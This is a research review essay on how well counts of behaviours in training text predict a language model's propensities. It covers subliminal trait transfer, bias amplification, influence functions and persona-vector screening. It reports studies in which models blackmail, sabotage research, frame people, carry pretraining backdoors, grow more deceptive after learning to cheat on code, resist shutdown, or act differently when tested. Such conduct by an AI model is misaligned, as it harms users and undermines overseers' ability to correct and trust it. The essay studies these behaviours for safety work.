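The type of example matters as much when developers want to improve behavior. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in tests where it could use blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They began by training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in nearly the same situations. Even with that many closely matched examples, the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

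The researchers then generated new responses to such situations by instructing the model to think about ethics and rules, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses showed the same behavior as before but also explained the reasons for it. The researchers also tried a dataset in which the user, rather than the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gives careful advice.

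| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists temptation and explains why | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations closer to the test. The model trained on the advice also did better in a broader assessment of misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the temptation examples, hardly ever used blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

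Much of the benefit came from how well the responses were written. As the last step in producing the advice, Claude revised each response to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, although both versions covered the same kinds of user dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why a behavior makes sense. Their results fit that explanation, but revision can change many things about a response besides the reasons it gives, and they didn't test the effect of the reasons separately.

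The paper also mentions a counterpart to inoculation. Training the model on good responses reduced misconduct more when those responses came after an instruction to stop at nothing. In terms of characters, behaving well against such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character than behaving well without one.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A careful reader could notice something odd about all the fine-tuning data so far, even the recorder solos. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also acquire a trait from text that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

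1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists without the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often says "cat". In one version of the experiment, from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), it did so 87% of the time after training on about 25,800 lists, none of which mentioned cats.

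Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize a theoretical explanation by Cloud and colleagues, which relies on the teacher and student having started from the same parameters. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the preference. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output changes with the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and d is

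d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on number lists therefore tends to move the student's parameters in the direction that produced the love of cats. If the student started from different parameters, the difference between the two models is no longer the small change d, and the argument doesn't apply. It also doesn't strictly cover teachers that only have an instruction in their prompt and whose parameters never changed.

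Experimental evidence mostly indicates that a shared starting point matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly on Pythia models with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up more inclined to name the teacher's animal than every comparison student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% did, and the median gain was under one point. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is usually very weak.

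Skills can pass between models in a similar way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that had learned to count the letters in words and then answered general instructions. A student from the same base model improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points after training on those answers. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its comparison model.

Tang and colleagues also looked for what in the lists caused the effect. They replaced every number with a random draw from those the teacher tended to write first, which preserved only the frequencies of the numbers. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% remained in larger OLMo models. So the training text sometimes did contain a predictive frequency, but it was the frequency of particular numbers, and we can't use it to predict anything about cats unless we already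 know how the model connects the two.

Researchers disagree about how easily this happens. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions each change can take. They found the strongest effect at intermediate ranks and none with full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily as the rank rose, from 87% at rank 1 to 3% with full fine-tuning. But they also produced it at high ranks by penalizing large changes, and with full fine-tuning by using far more data. They suspect that any constraint favoring simple solutions, including LoRA, strengthens the effect.

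Adding new lists helped more than repeating the same ones. Similarly, Berglund and colleagues found that paraphrases taught a model far more than identical copies. A count of training text should therefore at least distinguish new examples from repeats.

The trait may also appear only in a narrow context. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 98% of answers with the ChatGPT prompt and 1% with a prompt that identified it as Qwen.

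### How often small amounts of text matter

In most of these experiments, models trained on the small dataset last, so no later training counteracted it. Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AIs also had larger effects when they came late in training. The main exception is Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, which spread the documents throughout pretraining. When the researchers continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the triggered examples. They didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive, although one study found that gibberish backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

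The researchers also made the data far more consistent than natural text usually is. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers, the models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Training a model to cheat on real coding problems made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it still scored zero on their test of broad misalignment.

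Striking results are also more likely to attract attention. Cloud and colleagues' open Qwen model picked up a preference for only four animals. Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins at any rank, and none for any animal they tried with Llama 3.1. Feng and colleagues report each setup at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so their 87% is closer to a best case than a typical one. Even Domingues and colleagues' broad comparison used datasets chosen because they were known to cause misalignment.

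Meanwhile, models trained on small sets of secure code, correct advice or popular tastes behaved about as well as before. None of these studies randomly sampled the kinds of small datasets that developers use and measured how many had a large effect, so we can't tell how often such datasets would cause a forecast based on counting to fail.

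## When frequency is a usable proxy for propensity

How much these failures matter depends on what the count is for. A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of one that is harder to measure. A count of training text could serve as a proxy for propensity by meeting any of three standards, which usually get harder in this order. The first is direction, which means the propensity rises when developers add text that shows the behavior and falls when they remove some. The second is ranking, which means the count puts several behaviors in the order in which a model tends to produce them, or several models in order of their tendency toward one behavior. The third is predicting a rate, such as an insult in 2% of replies.

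Suppose propensity is a function f of a behavior's count in the training text. To predict whether propensity rises or falls when the count changes, we only need f to rise over the relevant range, for one behavior and one way of training. Ranking by propensity also requires f to be nearly the same for everything in the ranking, and predicting a rate requires the actual values of f. Studies usually report correlations, which don't establish a rate. For example, if three behaviors make up 1%, 2% and 3% of the text and 10%, 20% and 30% of the outputs, the correlation is 1, but each behavior is ten times as common in the outputs as in the text.

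### Words and facts

Counts do best at predicting single words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined over 1,400 pretraining snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each snapshot gave to over 110,000 words in ordinary sentences that were not in the training text. They tried to predict the logarithms of these probabilities from three quantities: how common the word is overall, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar in meaning it is to the preceding words.

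The three quantities together explained the most variation early in training, between 86% and 98% depending on the model. At that stage, a model relies most on how common a word is and can't yet do much else. The fit then got worse, especially in the largest models, but after the earliest steps the three quantities always explained at least half of the variation.

As overall word frequency lost influence, the frequency of five-word sequences gained it. We would expect this shift from the training loss, because the frequency of five-word sequences is a conditional frequency. The shift was never complete, and the models continued to give common words somewhat too much probability. Counts from a different collection of web text worked almost as well as counts from the model's own training text, which helps anyone studying a model whose developer keeps the data secret.

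Counts also help predict which facts a model gets right. Merullo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models did better on questions with more frequent terms, including one by Razeghi and colleagues (2022) on numerical reasoning. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) compared four kinds of task. They matched phrases in each question with related phrases in its answer and counted the documents in the Pile that contained both. They divided this count by the count for the question phrase to get a conditional frequency, then compared it with the probability that Pythia models gave to the answer phrase.

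The relationship was strongest for trivia questions, with a rank correlation of more than 0.35. A correlation of that size is useful over thousands of questions but leaves many exceptions. The relationship was weaker on MMLU and not statistically significant for translation or grade-school mathematics. The mathematics result is hard to interpret because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

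The translation result shows that a count can predict capability without predicting propensity. The models translated better when the Pile had more matching phrase pairs, but their choice of words didn't follow the frequencies of those pairs, and larger models produced more pairs that appear nowhere in the Pile. Similarly, a count of text about deception might be a better predictor of how well a model can deceive than of how often it will.

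Even for trivia, the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions to be more or less like the Pile or OLMo's pretraining text. With no change to its training text, an OLMo model trained to follow instructions answered 29% of the questions correctly when the instructions were more like pretraining text and 10% when they were less like it.

### Political opinions

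An opinion is closer to a propensity than a fact is, since a model that knows both sides of an argument can still tend to support one. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the opinions of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia with their training text on eight policy positions, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. They sampled documents from each dataset and used language models to pick out the political ones and decide whether each supported or opposed a position. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the stance of the text is

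(S − O) / (S + O).

The researchers measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European voting guides, such as a proposal for free childcare. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version.

The correlation between text and model over the eight positions averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 for the base version of Olmo 3 and its pretraining text, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.99. It was 0.66 for Pythia, with an interval that included zero, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

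These figures support using the text to rank positions within a model, but not to rank models, because the datasets were too similar. The stances of the four datasets used before post-training correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so Olmo 3's opinions would probably have matched Falcon's training text nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association and don't claim that changing the text would change the model's opinions proportionally.

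The formula for stance also ignores how much text there is on a subject. Doubling both the supporting and the opposing documents on migration leaves the result unchanged, because the formula measures the balance of opinion. A count of documents about migration would not indicate which side the model takes.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with 32 US Supreme Court cases. The models' opinions strongly reflected the leanings of the pretraining text but did not correlate strongly with the opinions of surveyed Americans. However, only two of the eight models had trained on exactly the text that the researchers analyzed. Xu and colleagues also found no significant correlation with post-training text, whereas the highest correlation in the other study, 0.96, was between Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning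 and its fine-tuning text.

### When a better answer replaces the frequent one

Frequency can also lose its influence on a model's behavior during training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about 211 million times in the pretraining text they used and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that picks the more familiar name will get this wrong. But that strategy often works because larger countries tend to be mentioned more.

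At many points during training, the researchers tested how well they could predict a model's choices from three things: which name had appeared more often in its training text so far, which name came first in the question, and which answer was correct. They then removed each of these in turn and measured how much worse their predictions became.

They began with models of 163 million parameters, trained on 1.1 billion tokens. In every version, the models first chose the more frequent name, a habit that peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. What happened next depended on how many worked comparisons the researchers had added to the text:

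| Worked comparisons, as a share of the text | What the models did after the early phase |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Chose by position in the question until the end of training |
| 0.1% | Chose by position, then increasingly by the correct answer |
| 1% | Went directly to the correct answer |

When the researchers selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early habit became much weaker. This is evidence that the uneven mention counts caused the habit, although the new selection also changed what the text was about. The habit never disappeared completely. Even late in training, models that had learned the task did better when the correct answer was also the more frequent name.

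The same order appeared in OLMo 2 models, which learned from pretraining text without added comparisons. After 9 billion tokens, frequency best explained the 32-billion-parameter model's choices on 15 of 18 versions of the task. By about 400 billion tokens, it had begun to choose the larger country because it was larger. The 13-billion-parameter model took about a trillion tokens to do the same, and the two smaller models never did.

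A forecast based on name counts would therefore have been right about the 32-billion-parameter model near the start of training but often wrong later. The number of worked comparisons was a better predictor of the small models' final behavior, but there was a threshold, since raising the share of comparisons from zero to 0.01% made no difference. It isn't clear how far this applies to misconduct. Once a model can work out the correct answer to a question about land area, giving that answer lowers the loss. Insults have no correct alternative of that kind, so their frequency in similar contexts may continue to matter throughout pretraining.

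### When the output is more lopsided than the text

A model can also exaggerate a pattern in its training text, which researchers call bias amplification. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied this with 220 occupations and an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. For each occupation, they counted words for men and women in the sentences that mention it in Dolma, the model's pretraining text, and in passages the model wrote about people in that job. They scored each occupation by its distance from an even split, so a score of 0.25 means one gender accounts for 75% of the mentions. The table gives the average and three of the 22 sectors.

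| Sector | Pretraining text | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model kept the direction of the imbalance and much of the ranking, but its imbalance was larger than the text's. Its average score of 0.35 corresponds to a split of 85 to 15, compared with 75 to 25 in the text.

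Part of this increase may come from the way Thaler and colleagues counted. They looked at single sentences in the training text, but they classified each of the model's responses as a whole and discarded any that mentioned both genders. Suppose that every response has two gendered words and that each is male 75% of the time, independently of the other. Then 90% of the remaining responses are male, even though only 75% of the gendered words the model produced were. Most real responses are about one person and stay with one gender, so the distortion is probably smaller.

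Post-training had a much larger effect. The final model mentioned women more often than men in most occupations, the reverse of the pattern in the pretraining text. Healthcare support, which had the lowest score of any sector in the text, now had the highest, probably because a general shift toward women made an evenly split sector lopsided.

Counting gendered mentions in the post-training text would not have predicted this reversal. In the fine-tuning examples, 61% of these mentions were male. The answers that preference optimization favored were also slightly skewed toward men, but the answers it penalized were more skewed. Thaler and colleagues suggest that pushing the model away from the penalized answers increased the number of women in its output. If so, the difference between the favored and penalized answers mattered, and a total count across all the text would hide it.

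In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found a similar shift in Olmo 3. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying a gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimization and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's workers had been women, the shares after these stages would be 70%, 73% and 76%.

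In the fine-tuning text, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, so counting gendered words predicts the direction of the change but greatly underestimates its size. Most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men, so counting those mentions predicts the wrong direction. Some of the first jump may be due to the prompts, because the base model had to continue the opening of a story and the later versions received an instruction. The later versions all had the same prompts, and the odds still rose from one to the next, but those increases could be due to chance.

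The base model's stereotypes remained after post-training, and carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. So a count can rank occupations within a model but still predict the wrong direction of change if post-training shifts all the occupations the same way.

### Conditions that favor the proxy

A count is more reliable when the behavior is a surface pattern, such as a slur or a stock phrase, because the loss applies to tokens and the count is therefore close to what training acts on. Deception is much harder to count because it depends on what the speaker knows, so a lie can have exactly the same words as an honest mistake.

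Counting by speaker and stance also helps, since both affect what a model learns from a passage. For a chatbot, the most relevant speaker is an AI assistant. In the political studies, the strong correlations came from the balance between support and opposition, not from the amount of text on each subject.

Frequency is a better proxy for propensity in base models than in finished assistants, because pretraining rewards matching the text and much of post-training rewards something else. The gender studies show that post-training can reverse a tendency, and Tice and colleagues saw a similar reversal after adding documents about misaligned AIs throughout training.

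Comparisons between models are safest when their training runs differ only in the text in question. Model size, the amount of other text and the order of training can all change the effect of a given count, so the same f may not apply to two models from different developers. Developers can also use matched runs to estimate f. They can train several small models on different amounts of a behavior, measure how often each model produces it, and plot the results as a curve. The curve gives a rate for a given amount, but only for similar models and prompts.

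Finally, there should be no concentrated data late in training, since it can outweigh far more earlier text while adding little to a count over all phases. Even then, a count would miss cases such as subliminal learning and Souly and colleagues' backdoor.

When all of these conditions hold, a count should give the right direction and often the right ranking. Most questions about an assistant's safety do not meet at least two of them, because they concern complex behavior in a post-trained model.

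### A reviewer with 40,000 documents

In an invented example, a reviewer searches a developer's training text and finds 40,000 documents that show AI deception, including novels, news reports, safety research, jokes and chat transcripts. The reviewer reads a random sample of 400. In 24 of them, an AI assistant deceives the user it is talking to, and the other 376 only describe AI deception or show it in some other setting.

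The share of assistant-style demonstrations is 24/400, or 6%. Its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) ≈ 0.012,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from 3.7% to 8.3%. Applied to all 40,000 documents, that is about 1,500 to 3,300 demonstrations, with a best estimate of 2,400.

This smaller number is more useful than 40,000 because it counts the text that most resembles what the finished model will do. When the model learns to predict one of these transcripts, it learns that an assistant's next words can be a lie. A thriller about a scheming computer provides much less evidence about how an assistant answers a question about a refund. The other documents are still relevant because descriptions of AI systems can also change how a model behaves, and the reviewer might separately code those that present deception as typical of AI assistants. But a single total gives a detective story the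 same weight as a transcript.

The reviewer also needs to know when the model trained on the demonstrations. Suppose there are 2,400 of them, totaling 2.4 million tokens. In a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's, they would make up about 0.00004% of the text. In a midtraining phase of 100 billion tokens, their share would be 60 times as large. If they were all in a set of 20,000 fine-tuning conversations, they would make up 12% of the examples that define the assistant. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use midtraining to instill chosen behaviors with small sets of machine-written text, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a small number of documents was spread thinly through pretraining.

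Neither figure gives a rate of deception. To calculate the conditional frequency, the reviewer would also need the number of transcripts in which an assistant could have deceived but didn't. With 57,600 of these honest transcripts, deception would make up 4% of the total, and with 6 million, about 0.04%. Even then, the frequency would describe the text rather than the finished model.

The confidence interval accounts only for random error in sampling 400 documents. It doesn't account for deceptive transcripts that the search missed, perhaps because they never use the word "deceive", or for coding mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly coded eight honest transcripts as deceptive, the true share would be 4% and the best estimate would fall to 1,600. The reviewer should also check for duplicates.

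### Removing the text and training again

The most direct way to find out how a kind of text affects a model is an ablation run, in which researchers train one model with the text and another without it. This measures the effect instead of inferring it from a count. The main drawback is cost, since each comparison requires at least two training runs, and more to measure how much results vary by chance. Most ablation runs therefore use models far smaller than commercial ones.

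It is also hard to remove one thing from training text without changing others. When Chan and colleagues evened out the mentions of countries, they had to drop some text about American politics and add text about places like Madagascar, which may have changed more than the counts. Filters for toxicity and for text about AI have the same problem.

A model may also learn a behavior from the text that remains after examples of it are removed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase of the form "a beautiful five days" from a training set. The models still learned to accept such phrases because related constructions remained. Similarly, if removing transcripts of deceptive assistants made no difference to a model's behavior, the transcripts could still have had an effect, since the model might have learned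 the same behavior from other text.

### Tracing an output back to the text

Influence functions estimate the result of an ablation without training a second model. For a training passage z and an output z′, the score is

influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the passage, which determines how training on it would change the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change, and its inverse adjusts for some changes raising that loss more than others. Multiplying by the gradient for the output gives the effect of those changes on the output's probability. A positive score means the model would be less likely to produce the output if the passage had not been in the training data.

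The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can invert it exactly for a large model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the pretraining passages that had contributed most to an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it enjoys living and learning.

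In the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal doesn't want its human crew to leave. The next two were a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert and a dialogue between the body parts of someone with a chronic illness. A count of text about rogue AIs would include the first passage but not the other two, which share only the theme of wanting to go on living. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

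Grosse and colleagues also found that influence is usually spread over many passages, so removing the top few would rarely remove a behavior. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, because the score requires a gradient for every passage. They also used pretrained models, although the answer about shutdown came from a fine-tuned assistant. The scores describe small changes around the finished model, so they can miss larger reorganizations during training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that have gone through both pretraining and fine-tuning, but one of its main tests of accuracy and speed used a network with under two million parameters in its main layers.

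Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions identify the training text that teaches a model a grammatical pattern or a fact. They removed all examples of the pattern or fact from a training set and confirmed that a model trained on the rest failed to learn it. They then checked whether those examples received high influence scores for a model trained on the full set. On average, the high-scoring passages were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. They also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones only 30% to 55% of the time.

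Different attribution methods can give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. A reviewer who relies on influence scores should therefore check whether a second method identifies the same text.

### Screening text with persona vectors

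Screening text before training takes less compute with the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil or sycophancy. A developer runs the model on each example and measures how far the activations lie along the trait's direction. The developer can also subtract the same measurement for the answer the model would have given by itself, since an example no more flattering than the model's usual answers shouldn't make the model more flattering. The developer can then remove the highest-scoring examples.

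This needs no second training run and no Hessian. *Concept Influence* (2026) used different methods to remove the worst examples from datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the remaining data. Vector-based methods reduced sycophancy and Llama's "evil" trait more than influence functions did.

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller and more uniform than pretraining text, so these results may not extend to screening trillions of tokens. The method can detect only traits for which someone has built a vector, and it requires access to the model's activations. A high score doesn't guarantee the expected effect, as Vetter and colleagues found when they trained models on web pages selected with a related technique.

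### Testing the model itself

Once a model exists, researchers can measure its propensity directly. This gives the rate at which the model produces the behavior, which a count of examples in the training text can't provide, and it includes the effects of every training phase.

Measuring a model's propensity can take many samples. Ceron and colleagues collected over 500,000 answers per model to measure eight opinions, because answers varied with the wording. Rare behavior requires many samples for another reason. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, and when none is seen, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for p is about 3/n. A thousand answers without misbehavior are therefore compatible with misbehavior in one conversation out of 334, which would be frequent in a product with millions of users.

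The larger weakness is that the rate applies only to the prompts tested. Those prompts may miss a backdoor, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Testing also doesn't identify which text caused a behavior, so it does little to help developers decide what to change before the next training run.

Reading the training text can improve such tests. The reviewer with 24 deceptive transcripts could note what the users ask for and what the assistants lie about, then put the finished model in the same situations. If the model lies more often in those situations than in similar ones the transcripts don't cover, that would be a reason to pay for an ablation run.
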